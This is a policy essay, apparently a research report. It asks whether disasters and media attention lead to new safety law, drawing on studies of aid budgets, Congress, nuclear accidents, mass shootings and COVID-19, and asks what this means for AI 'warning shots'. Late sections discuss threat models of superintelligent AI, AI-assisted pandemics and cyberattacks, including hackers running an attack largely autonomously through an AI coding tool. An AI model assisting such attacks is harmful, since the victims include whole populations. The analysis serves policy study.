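A lack of news coverage could also influence annual budgets. Most of the donors deliberately gave money to "forgotten" crises, and the European Commission's aid department set aside 15% of its funding for them. Almost all of these donors identified such crises with an index that counted low media coverage as one of its four criteria. Officials in each government assumed that other governments followed the news. If all of them were right that news had little effect on their own budgets, they were correcting for a bias that hardly existed.

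Two of the findings conflict with Robinson's model. Officials did not think that policy uncertainty made coverage more influential, since they generally knew what response a crisis needed. They also said that the amount and prominence of coverage mattered more than its content, whereas Robinson's model requires critical and empathetic framing. His conditions may not be necessary for small decisions. Sending an extra million to earthquake victims requires no change of policy, and a minister can see the advantage of announcing it without critical coverage. His conditions may still be necessary for larger decisions, such as sending an army.

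### Waiting for a busy news day

If governments believe that news coverage has consequences, we would expect some to try to avoid it. Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching*, compared the dates of Israeli and Palestinian attacks from 2000 to 2011 with how much time American television news gave to other major stories. Israeli attacks were more likely, and killed more people, when other stories dominated American news the next day.

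To rule out coincidence, they then used events scheduled in advance, such as US elections, presidential inaugurations and major sports events. Zhuravskaya (2017) reports in a later summary, *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, that Israel attacked on 53.2% of the days before such events, compared with 38.7% of other days.

Several details make deliberate timing the most likely explanation. Israeli attacks did not increase around natural disasters, which fill the news but are unpredictable. The pattern appeared in attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, but not in attacks with light ones. It was absent from targeted killings of suspected militants, which the army considered too urgent to postpone. Palestinian attacks showed no such timing. In 2002, shortly before he became the Israeli army's chief of staff, Moshe Ya'alon said that the army scheduled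 helicopter operations after dark because they were harder to photograph.

The timing of Israel's attacks depended on coverage the next day, although American television was more likely to report an attack the same day. Durante and Zhuravskaya examined the broadcasts to find out why. Same-day and next-day reports were equally likely to give the number of victims, but next-day reports were much more likely to tell victims' personal stories, interview their relatives and show funerals. Israel therefore seems to have worried more about Americans seeing who the victims were than about them learning how many people had died.

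These results show that a government expected coverage to harm it and planned accordingly, but not that the coverage would have changed American policy. American presidents seem to make a similar calculation. Djourelova and Durante (2021), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, studied four decades of executive orders and found that presidents were more likely to sign them just before busy news days, but only when the opposing party held power in Congress, where it could draw attention to an unpopular order.

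### Congress when the news is elsewhere

Passing a law is harder than declaring disaster relief, partly because companies and other organised interests can lobby against it. Two teams of economists have used distracting events to study how members of the US House of Representatives vote when voters and campaign donors may want different things.

*Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress* (Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan, 2018) covers 200 large natural disasters in the United States and votes on 1,525 bills. When a disaster struck, the evening news cut its coverage of politics for about three days. On the day of the disaster and the day after, the link between donations and votes more than doubled, as members of Congress became more likely to side with the groups that had given them the most. The same was true of members from states the disaster had not hit, so damage to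 their own states cannot explain it. The cut in coverage was only about 0.6 minutes per broadcast, which seems too little to change many votes. Kaplan and colleagues treat it as a sign of a wider fall in public attention, including in local news and everyday conversation.

Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, examined 666 votes between 2005 and 2018 and also estimated what each member's voters wanted. Normally, an extra $11,000 from groups that opposed the majority view in a district was associated with an 8.3-point increase in votes against that view. When a disaster, terrorist attack or mass shooting dominated the news, the same sum was associated with a 20.8-point increase. They estimated voters' views from those of residents who donate to political causes. These donors are richer than most people, but the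 estimates agreed well with surveys and Californian referendum results.

Neither team claims to show that donations buy votes. Groups often give to politicians who already agree with them, and a distracted public may leave those politicians free to vote as they prefer. Either way, the news changes how far members depart from what their voters want, which suggests that public attention restrains them.

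The teams disagree about whether party leaders exploit the distraction. Balles and colleagues found that under divided government, leaders moved some controversial bills to a vote just after a shock. Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that leaders rescheduled votes. The results may differ because the teams chose different events. Kaplan and colleagues left out attacks and shootings because these can change what interest groups want, as when a massacre leads to a debate over gun control. The two studies share much of their data on donations and votes, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

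Attention could therefore help a safety bill that voters support and an industry opposes, including one on AI, if the vote takes place while people are still watching. But both studies covered bills that had already reached a final vote in the House. Most bills never get that far, and a committee chair can stop one without casting a recorded vote.

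## Nuclear accidents and mass shootings: when shocks become law

A legislature has to pass a new safety law, and then an agency has to turn it into detailed requirements. Nuclear accidents and American mass shootings are better evidence about these steps than foreign crises, because governments had to decide whether to put new restrictions on companies and citizens at home.

### Kingdon's streams and Birkland's organised groups

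John Kingdon, who coined the term "focusing event", also proposed the best-known explanation of why a few problems lead to new policy and most do not. As Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises it, three "streams" run through a political system more or less independently:

- Problems: conditions that people have come to think the government should deal with, sometimes because of an accident.
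- Policies: proposals that specialists work out, often long before anyone in power wants them.
- Politics: elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups.

A policy window opens when problems, policies and politics briefly come together. Lobbyists, campaigners and researchers, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, then try to present the proposal they already favour as the answer to the problem getting attention. They need to have it ready in advance. Attention often moves on before anyone can work out options from scratch, so most windows close unused (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016).

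After a problem reaches the agenda, lawmakers still have to adopt a policy. Signé describes later research that distinguishes an agenda window, which produces a proposal or a promise, from a decision window, in which someone has to assemble a majority. Vetoes and party numbers matter much more in the decision window.

Kingdon's framework is too easy to apply after the fact, because once a law has passed, a researcher can always say that a window must have been open. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, acknowledge the complaint that studies using the framework often fail to define or measure its main concepts consistently.

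In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland (1997) compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that these focusing events do not automatically create an opportunity to change policy. Their effect depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them and on how clear the causes and the harm are. He contrasts two American cases. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 caused highly visible damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident caused damage that nobody could see, came when the debate was already polarised, and had less concrete results.

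The oil spill is encouraging for people who hope an AI failure will lead to legislation, but Congress had already spent fourteen years arguing over what an oil spill law should contain. A new bill drafted in the week after an AI failure would have much less prior debate to build on.

### Three Mile Island: new rules without a new law

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators did not realise that coolant was escaping. Their actions made matters worse, and part of the core melted.

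Of the three famous nuclear accidents, Three Mile Island is the closest to a warning shot. Very little radioactivity escaped, and the dose at the edge of the site was about one millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. But for several days experts could not rule out a hydrogen explosion inside the reactor, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children living nearby to leave. About 140,000 people left. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days before the accident.

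The domestic response was substantial. Stephen Burns, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who worked there at the time, describes it in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018). A presidential commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. President Carter rejected a proposal to put a single administrator in charge of the NRC but reorganised the agency and gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency responsibility for emergency planning outside the plants. The NRC made power companies write and rehearse emergency plans. In 1980 it sent them a long list of further requirements, which it enforced through licensing reviews, orders and new regulations.

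The industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Power companies fund the institute, which inspects their plants and compares their performance, so managers of a badly run plant have to answer to their peers as well as to the government.

This seems to contradict Birkland's judgement that the accident achieved little, but Congress and the regulator responded differently. A 1954 law required a licence to run a nuclear plant and let the regulator change the licence's conditions. The regulator could therefore impose expensive requirements while supporters and opponents of nuclear power remained deadlocked in Congress. On the five levels of response, most of this was action under existing powers, yet it cost the industry more than many new laws would have. The United States has no comparable licence for advanced AI models.

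The Three Mile Island accident produced no treaty. The harm stayed in Pennsylvania, and American regulators could correct most of the failings themselves. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, began offering safety reviews of individual plants, but only to governments that asked. It also produced guidelines on how countries should notify one another of an accident and help afterwards. The guidelines remained voluntary for the next few years.

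### Chernobyl: two conventions in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried fallout across much of Europe. The Soviet authorities did not tell other countries. They admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation two days later and Sweden pressed them.

No general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours of a nuclear accident, so the missing rule was obvious. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two binding conventions at the IAEA. One requires a state to notify others of an accident that could spread dangerous radioactive material across a border, and the other covers emergency assistance. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, the notification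 convention came into force a month later and now has 136 parties.

Flakus and Johnson, writing as IAEA officials, called this a very short time. The talks went quickly partly because the agency already employed both nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. It also helped that both the Soviet Union and the United States were members, so governments that distrusted each other did not have to agree on who should host the talks. The negotiators started from the voluntary guidelines written after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Those guidelines helped produce a treaty in 1986, after a worse accident had made governments want one.

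The negotiators also put off the difficult question of how safe reactors had to be. A duty to warn neighbouring countries costs a power company almost nothing. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls the two conventions a considerable achievement but says they "underline the determination" of governments to keep control over nuclear matters at home.

Agreements that threatened this control, or cost money, took much longer. Work on a safety convention made little progress until 1990. Governments adopted one in 1994, which relies on national reports and criticism from other members and has no penalties. A 1997 convention on extra compensation for victims came into force in 2015. Western European governments agreed in 2004 to revise an older compensation treaty, and the revisions came into force in 2022, 36 years after the explosion.

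Chernobyl is good evidence that a frightening accident can lead to binding international law within months, but the law passed that quickly created a narrow duty to share information. The closest equivalent for AI would be a duty to report serious incidents to other governments, which is much less demanding than a limit on what companies may build.

### Fukushima: a plan, and a treaty amendment that failed

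In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns. The accident drew enormous coverage and received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. That September the IAEA's members endorsed a non-binding international action plan.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a stronger measure, a new paragraph in the 1994 safety convention that would require plants to be designed to prevent accidents and to avoid long-term contamination if one happened. The proposal applied these objectives to existing plants too, which could have meant expensive alterations. Diplomats told Swissinfo that American and Russian envoys were working together to stop the amendment, although relations between the two countries were at their worst since the Cold War. The United States was the largest producer of nuclear power,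 and Russia was the largest exporter of reactors.

Two-thirds of the governments voting had been enough to call a conference on the proposal, but the conference itself worked by consensus, so a few opponents could block it. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the members concluded on 9 February 2015 that they could not agree on the amendment and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration endorses similar aims, but as principles to guide governments "as appropriate", and it asks for improvements to older plants where these are "reasonably practicable". Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* attributes the amendment's failure to the United States.

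The conference's president, Rafael Grossi, gave a reasonable defence of the outcome. Nearly every member with nuclear plants had already reassessed the plants' safety or promised to, and he feared that a split vote would leave the world with two sets of rules. The declaration also required governments to report on what they were doing. So Fukushima did change how plants operate, mostly through national regulators, as Three Mile Island had.

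Germany went much further. In 2011 its parliament voted to close every nuclear reactor in the country by the end of 2022 because of the Fukushima accident, which had harmed nobody in Germany. This is about as costly and general as a restriction can be. The decision also fits Birkland's argument closely. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party that had served in government, and a 2002 phase-out law that Angela Merkel's government had weakened only months before the accident. Campaigners had a proposal ready and a public that already thought nuclear power was dangerous, so they needed only to change Merkel's mind.

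### What differed between the accidents

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in other countries | None of note | Fallout across much of Europe | Slight |
| Main gap in the rules | Training and emergency planning in the US | No general duty to warn neighbours | Protection of older plants against extreme events |
| Proposal available | New licence conditions | Existing guidelines on notification and assistance | Stricter design rules, which major nuclear powers opposed |
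| International result | Voluntary guidelines and reviews | Two binding conventions | Voluntary action plan and declaration |

Comparing these accidents with other international scares suggests five conditions that make a binding agreement more likely:

1. An institution with technical expertise and diplomatic standing already exists.
2. Nobody can seriously dispute what caused the harm.
3. The harm crosses borders, so several governments have a direct interest.
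4. The main governments' political and economic interests point the same way.
5. A workable solution is ready to adopt.

Chernobyl met all five conditions on the narrow question of notification. Three Mile Island lacked the third, and Fukushima clearly lacked the fourth. With so few cases and overlapping conditions, it is impossible to tell which conditions are essential. A simpler explanation for Fukushima is that by 2011 governments had already agreed to the rules that demanded little of them, so only the more demanding ones were left.

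The 1987 Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree to costly restrictions too. Scientists warned in 1974 that common industrial chemicals could damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers held off regulation for about ten years. The discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985 made the problem urgent. By then the UN's environment programme had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading manufacturer, expected to profit from substitutes and had come to support international limits. The discovery would probably have achieved much less if manufacturers had been united in opposition and had no substitutes to sell.

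An AI failure would probably not meet several of these conditions. No international AI body has both the expertise and the standing of the IAEA, and investigators might struggle to determine whether a model, its developer or its user was to blame. Even a well-established institution may not be enough when governments dispute the cause, as they did with COVID-19.

### What American legislatures did after mass shootings

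Three accidents are too few to test the explanation they suggest. Mass shootings happen much more often, and American states make most of the country's gun law, so researchers can compare what fifty legislatures do after an attack. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, counted 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014. They included an attack if it killed at least four people, had no connection to gangs or other crime, and was not mainly a family killing. They also collected 20,409 gun bills and the 3,199 gun laws that states enacted from 1990 to 2014.

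For each shooting, Luca and colleagues compared the change in that state's legislation over the following year with the change in other states. This controls for fixed differences between states, such as Texas having more gun owners than New Jersey, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year. The method depends on the timing of shootings being close to random. Yousaf (2021) found in *Sticking to One's Guns* that it largely is, after accounting for population. Luca and colleagues also found that, of 32 economic, social and political factors, only unemployment predicted shootings.

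A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15%, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by about 2.3%. Yet mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths. By a very rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides.

News coverage probably contributed. An extra hour of gun stories on the three main evening news programmes in the ten days after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills. But deadlier shootings also get more coverage, and there were too few shootings for Luca and colleagues to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the deaths. The 15% estimate is therefore more reliable than the 13% estimate.

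The results for enacted laws are very different:

| In the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | 48% more | 11% more, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | 32% more | 7% more, not significant |
| Laws loosening gun control | 115% more | Fewer, not significant |
| Laws tightening gun control | No significant change | No significant change |

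The most detectable effect of mass shootings on gun law was that Republican legislatures made guns easier to obtain or carry. Their members sincerely argued that armed citizens can stop an attacker. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state expanded a programme for arming school staff so that teachers could take part. The number of bills suggests that shootings made legislatures take gun violence more seriously, and they may have, but a count of bills doesn't show whether the law became stricter or looser.

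Luca and colleagues suggest that the side that wanted fewer restrictions gained more because parties act on subjects where their supporters trust them and are likely to mobilise. In this period, gun-rights supporters were more likely than their opponents to write letters and give money, and gun-control organisations had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. This matches Birkland's finding, except that here the organised group with proposals ready wanted fewer restrictions after a massacre, the opposite of what most people would expect.

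Voters did not necessarily approve. Yousaf found that a mass shooting reduced the Republican vote share by about 1.7 percentage points in the county where it happened. A state party can easily withstand a loss in one county if its most active supporters elsewhere are pleased.

Luca and colleagues did not detect an effect of mass shootings on stricter laws, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Two people read a summary of each law to decide whether it tightened or loosened gun control, and they agreed only about half the time, so the researchers based this part of the analysis on 37% of the laws. They also could not measure national reactions, because their method removes any change that affects all states at once. Some individual shootings clearly preceded stricter laws, and other researchers have argued that the 1989 murder of schoolchildren in Stockton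 led to California's ban on assault weapons.

The deadliest attacks were also an exception, so a severe enough event may move politicians who ignore lesser ones. After shootings that killed ten or more people, both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed significantly more laws tightening gun control. This evidence is weak because it rests on only eleven cases, but it fits Florida's response to the Parkland shooting, which killed seventeen people. Within a month, the state's Republican legislature passed a law that raised the minimum age for buying a rifle and let courts take guns from dangerous people, but also let some school staff carry guns for the first time.

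The balance between supporters and opponents of gun control can also change. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters had become better organised, and that he expected them to have specific policies ready to promote after each new shooting. Meanwhile, more than 400 cities and towns had passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

AI policy does not divide the American parties as neatly as guns do, so the same partisan pattern may not appear. But the people best prepared to act after an AI failure might still be those who want lighter rules. A company could use the failure to argue for developing defensive AI faster, or for replacing stricter state laws with one weak national law. The bills that followed the Hugging Face hack are evidence of attention, as the gun study would lead one to expect.

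Attention may also lead to policy only for some kinds of AI problem. Signé cites a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced what American policymakers paid attention to when it was about the economy, but not when it was about ethics.

### The disasters that changed nothing

People who expect disasters to produce regulation often say that safety rules are "written in blood". Lupo (2023) makes a similar argument in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describing the history of high-technology regulation as "a path studded with incidents". He gives examples from cars and aviation and suggests that AI will probably follow the same pattern.

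Investigators discover things from crashes that nobody would have found otherwise, and they can use what they learn to write better rules. But a history that starts from existing rules and looks for the accidents behind them leaves out every accident that led to no rule. If ten out of 100 serious accidents each lead to a new law, a historian who studies those ten laws will find an accident behind every one and may conclude that accidents reliably produce laws, even though only one in ten did.

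Luca and colleagues avoided this mistake by starting with the shootings. Eisensee and Strömberg also avoided it, by including thousands of disasters that received no American relief. The nuclear comparison is weaker because it covers only the three most famous accidents, and less famous ones may have led to less change.

In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, people in Goiânia, Brazil, opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread its radioactive contents around the city. Several people died. Governments did not approve an international code on the safety of such materials until September 2000, and it was voluntary. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved no radioactive material, but they made governments worry that terrorists might use some, and in 2003 governments approved a stronger version of the code. Someone tracing the 2003 code back to Goiânia could easily miss that the deaths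 there had not led to any international code for thirteen years.

Lupo's example of American cars has a related problem. He links the move towards safer vehicle design in the late 1960s to the roughly 50,000 people who were dying on the roads each year by 1966. But road deaths had been very high for decades, and no single crash revealed them. The death toll made reform worthwhile without explaining why it came when it did. Campaigners and sympathetic legislators may have mattered more than any shock.

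The phrase also leaves out rules that governments made in advance. Western European countries agreed in 1960 on who should pay for damage from a nuclear accident, and a wider international convention followed in 1963, sixteen years before Three Mile Island. Governments wanted to protect possible victims and to encourage a young industry that feared unlimited claims. Because the industry supported the rules, governments did not need an accident to persuade them to act.

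## COVID-19 and the dispute over AI warning shots

COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, far more than any nuclear accident, and disrupted daily life in almost every country. If a disaster by itself could make governments prevent the next one, COVID-19 should have done so. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that it had not, and that warning shots from AI probably wouldn't change much either. He made this argument in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk.

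### Soares's argument from the pandemic

In early 2021 Soares had urged effective altruists to do everything they could to improve government policy on biological risks, because he saw it as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he thought the practice run had failed. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The pandemic was an enormous warning about dangerous pathogens. It cost trillions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.
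2. An obvious response was to ban gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily or killing more of the people it infects.
3. Governments came nowhere near a global ban, and the US government went on paying for such research.
4. Restricting AI would be much harder. A few researchers wanted to do the pathogen experiments, often with public money, whereas enormous commercial interests favour rapid AI development. The case for expecting an AI catastrophe is also more abstract.
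5. Governments that failed the easier test will probably fail the harder one, even after a warning.

Soares considered two reasons government action might still help with AI. The first was that AI might need only a small or imprecise push from governments, though he admitted he did not really understand this view. The second was that governments might have ignored good advice on pandemics because the advisers were young and unknown, in which case they might listen once those advisers held senior posts. He had some sympathy for this idea but wanted evidence. He wrote that anyone who counts on governments to wake up has to explain why the voices of reason would be so much louder in 2041 than in 2021.

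### Replies to Soares

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the response to COVID-19 is only one example. Governments are large and inconsistent, so they can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He thought this was the only viable counterargument he had heard, and suggested it left perhaps a 10% hope that governments would act sensibly on AI.

A commenter called Mau argued that governments had already done something harder than banning gain-of-function research by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, which many countries had strong reasons to want. Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed that this was probably harder, but pointed out that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure the smaller states they protected. Mau answered that a clear AI disaster might give the United States and China a similar shared interest. A third commenter recalled the researcher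 Anders Sandberg's finding that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, as with human cloning. That finding supports Soares, because it suggests that gain-of-function research should have been easy to ban, given how unpopular it is.

Others doubted that governments had received the warning at all, because officials who believed that the virus came from animals had no new reason to worry about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, replied that governments had also neglected investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses too. He added that the step from "this may have been a lab leak" to worrying about lab leaks is small, much smaller than the step from an accident with a fairly weak AI system to worrying about a superintelligent one.

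There was also some doubt about how hard anyone had pushed for a ban on gain-of-function research. Soares wrote that a "valiant effort" had achieved almost nothing, but when a commenter asked how much work effective altruists had put into a ban, nobody who replied named a campaign. If there was little lobbying, the lack of a ban is weaker evidence of what governments can do.

The researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah hoped that a frightening failure would persuade AI companies to spend more on safety and adopt specific precautions. They had never expected warning shots to work mainly through governments. Their hope was reasonable, because a company can change its own practices without a vote, and some already employed people who took the risk seriously. But a company that slows down on its own may lose ground to less cautious rivals, so voluntary action might not last without a law requiring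 it. Another commenter put the chance of a more cautious response at about 80%, mainly because he expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to safety research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, offered to bet against him.

Eli Lifland, another forecaster, broke the question into four quick guesses:

- a 75% chance that at least one warning shot happens
- a 50% chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for it
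- a 35% chance that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
- a 5% chance that the plan then turns a catastrophe into a good future

Multiplying these gives 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05, or about 0.66%, which Lifland considered fairly high for a single route to survival. The result is low mainly because of the last guess, which would limit it to 5% even if the other three were certain. But he was estimating the chance that a warning shot saves humanity, and a warning shot could produce useful rules without doing that. Much of the disagreement with Soares is about which of these outcomes people have in mind.

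### What governments did about dangerous pathogens

The fight over gain-of-function research began long before COVID-19. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how, in early 2012, American officials gave the virologist Michael Imperiale drafts of two papers on attempts to alter a lethal bird flu virus in ways that might let it spread among people. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and it later ended the pause.

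By the time Soares wrote, the pandemic had led to a Senate subcommittee hearing, *Revisiting Gain of Function Research*, and a 2021 Senate bill to make the pause permanent, but the bill had stalled and no law had passed. The Biden administration then issued a new oversight policy in 2024.

The larger change came on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). This executive order required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to stop funding it in China and other countries of concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, announced it would take no new applications for this research. Huxiu's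 *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, and they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent body will review projects that might fall under the ban, and scientists who fail to report that their research has come to fall under it can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya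 called the policy the first explicit prohibition.

Some scientists think the ban is badly designed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the ban could be too lax or too strict, depending largely on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

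The policy's reach is also limited. It states that stopping all such research would require a further law. Universities that take federal money must report risky experiments paid for by others, but the policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar procedures. Purely computational work, including designing new pathogens with AI, stays legal and mostly eligible for funding. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that officials chose to monitor this work instead of cutting off its funding.

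Preparation for the next pandemic has gone less far. President Biden's spending plans included $30 billion for it, but Congress dropped that item and approved much smaller sums. Governments have done little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean indoor air, although all three would help against a natural or an engineered virus. The World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, without the United States, but left the contested rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for a later annex. New American rules on screening synthetic DNA orders could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, but they cover only federally funded science. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could use an existing text to extend the rules to everyone.

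### Why the ban came in 2025

COVID-19 clearly contributed to the executive order on gain-of-function research. In the order, Trump blames the Biden administration for allowing risky research "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices". Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* reports that he justified the order with the theory that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from, so proof of a leak cannot explain the order's timing. The change of president explains it better. The people who took office in 2025 already believed the theory or wanted tighter control of research, and Bhattacharya had promised at his confirmation hearing to strengthen oversight.

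In Kingdon's terms, the pandemic supplied the problem and the earlier funding pause supplied a proposal, but the politics did not favour a ban until an election changed them. The pandemic probably made the order possible, since it is hard to imagine a president taking up such an obscure subject otherwise, but more than five years passed between the first cases and the signature.

Soares's critics can fairly say that later events have weakened his main example. He treated the lack of restrictions as settled, but the US government has since adopted its strictest policy ever on this research. The ban also partly answers his question about why the voices of reason would grow louder. People who want a restriction can gain power through an election, without spending decades rising through the ranks of government advisers.

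But the details mostly support him. He chose gain-of-function research because few people had a financial stake in it, and the government restricted only the research it funded. It used its existing powers over grants, the third of the five levels of response. Companies build nearly all of the most advanced AI models with private money, so the closest equivalent is privately funded gain-of-function research, which would still take a law to restrict. There is also no global ban on the research. And five years is a very long time in AI, where a model that frightened people in 2026 would be obsolete well before 2031.

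### Eight conditions for an effective warning shot

A framework posted on LessWrong in 2026 is meant to predict which AI disasters would lead to effective action, defined as restraints strong enough to prevent superintelligent AI from killing everyone. It lists eight conditions, which the table applies to an AI-assisted pandemic and an AI-assisted cyberattack on infrastructure such as power or water.

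| Condition | Meaning | Pandemic | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Plausible | Very plausible |
| Timely | It comes while prevention is still possible | Doubtful | Probably |
| Visceral | People notice it and feel its effects | Yes | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough for people to share a moment of alarm | Yes | Doubtful, as attacks may worsen gradually |
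| Unexpected | It falls outside what people had thought plausible | Yes | Doubtful |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Doubtful | Probably |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available | A credible policy is ready, with people to promote it | Depends on earlier work | Depends on earlier work |

A pandemic would frighten people, but it might be very hard to connect to AI. Investigators still argue over the origins of COVID-19 and the 1918 flu. To link a new pandemic to AI, they would have to show that someone made the virus and that AI gave that person significant help. An AI company's records might show the help, but the company might not have kept them or might prefer to hide them. A careful attacker could also split the work between several accounts, or use a freely downloadable model that leaves no records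 with any company.

Even if investigators proved AI's connection to a pandemic, governments would meanwhile be using AI to design vaccines. The If Anyone Builds It page *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a scenario in which AI companies argue that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better pandemic defences. A severe pandemic could also occupy governments for years while slowing AI companies much less.

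A cyberattack is easier to attribute to AI, partly because attackers already use AI so widely that the next serious attack will probably involve it. Investigators may notice that the attacker wrote and changed code faster than a person could. AI companies also sometimes detect attacks themselves. In 2025, Anthropic found hackers using its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an operation autonomously.

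The alarm an attack causes depends more on its visible effects than on its technical sophistication. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but did not reach the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down anyway and paid a $4.4 million ransom, and drivers across the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. But experts have warned about such attacks for years, so the next one may not surprise anyone. People may also blame the country behind it, or decide that they need AI to defend themselves, as Anthropic argued about its own case.

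The framework is a sensible checklist, but nobody has tested it against a large set of disasters, and it doesn't show how much each condition matters. Several of its conditions resemble the five that seem to help produce treaties, especially a clear cause and a solution ready to adopt. The framework is probably too strict for modest responses such as a duty to report serious incidents, which can be adopted without the public turning against AI.

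The history of gain-of-function policy also suggests that a government can act on a disaster without proof of its cause. The framework rightly requires only that people *believe* AI was responsible. In 2025 the US government acted on an unproven account of a pandemic's origin because the people in charge accepted it. After an AI-assisted pandemic, the public might never agree on the cause, but a government that already distrusted AI companies could still restrict them. A government friendlier to those companies could use the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

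### Preparing people to recognise a warning

*Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this unpredictability makes planning more valuable. There would be little point in preparing if governments were sure to respond well or sure to respond badly, but if the response could go either way, a little work beforehand might decide it. A visible failure also makes it easier to ask politicians to act, because they would be responding to an event rather than a prediction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that much stronger action may become justified once there is better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A group wanting to hold him to this could ask now what evidence he would accept. After the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, one reader commented that the AI safety community might have been better placed if more people had read the essay.

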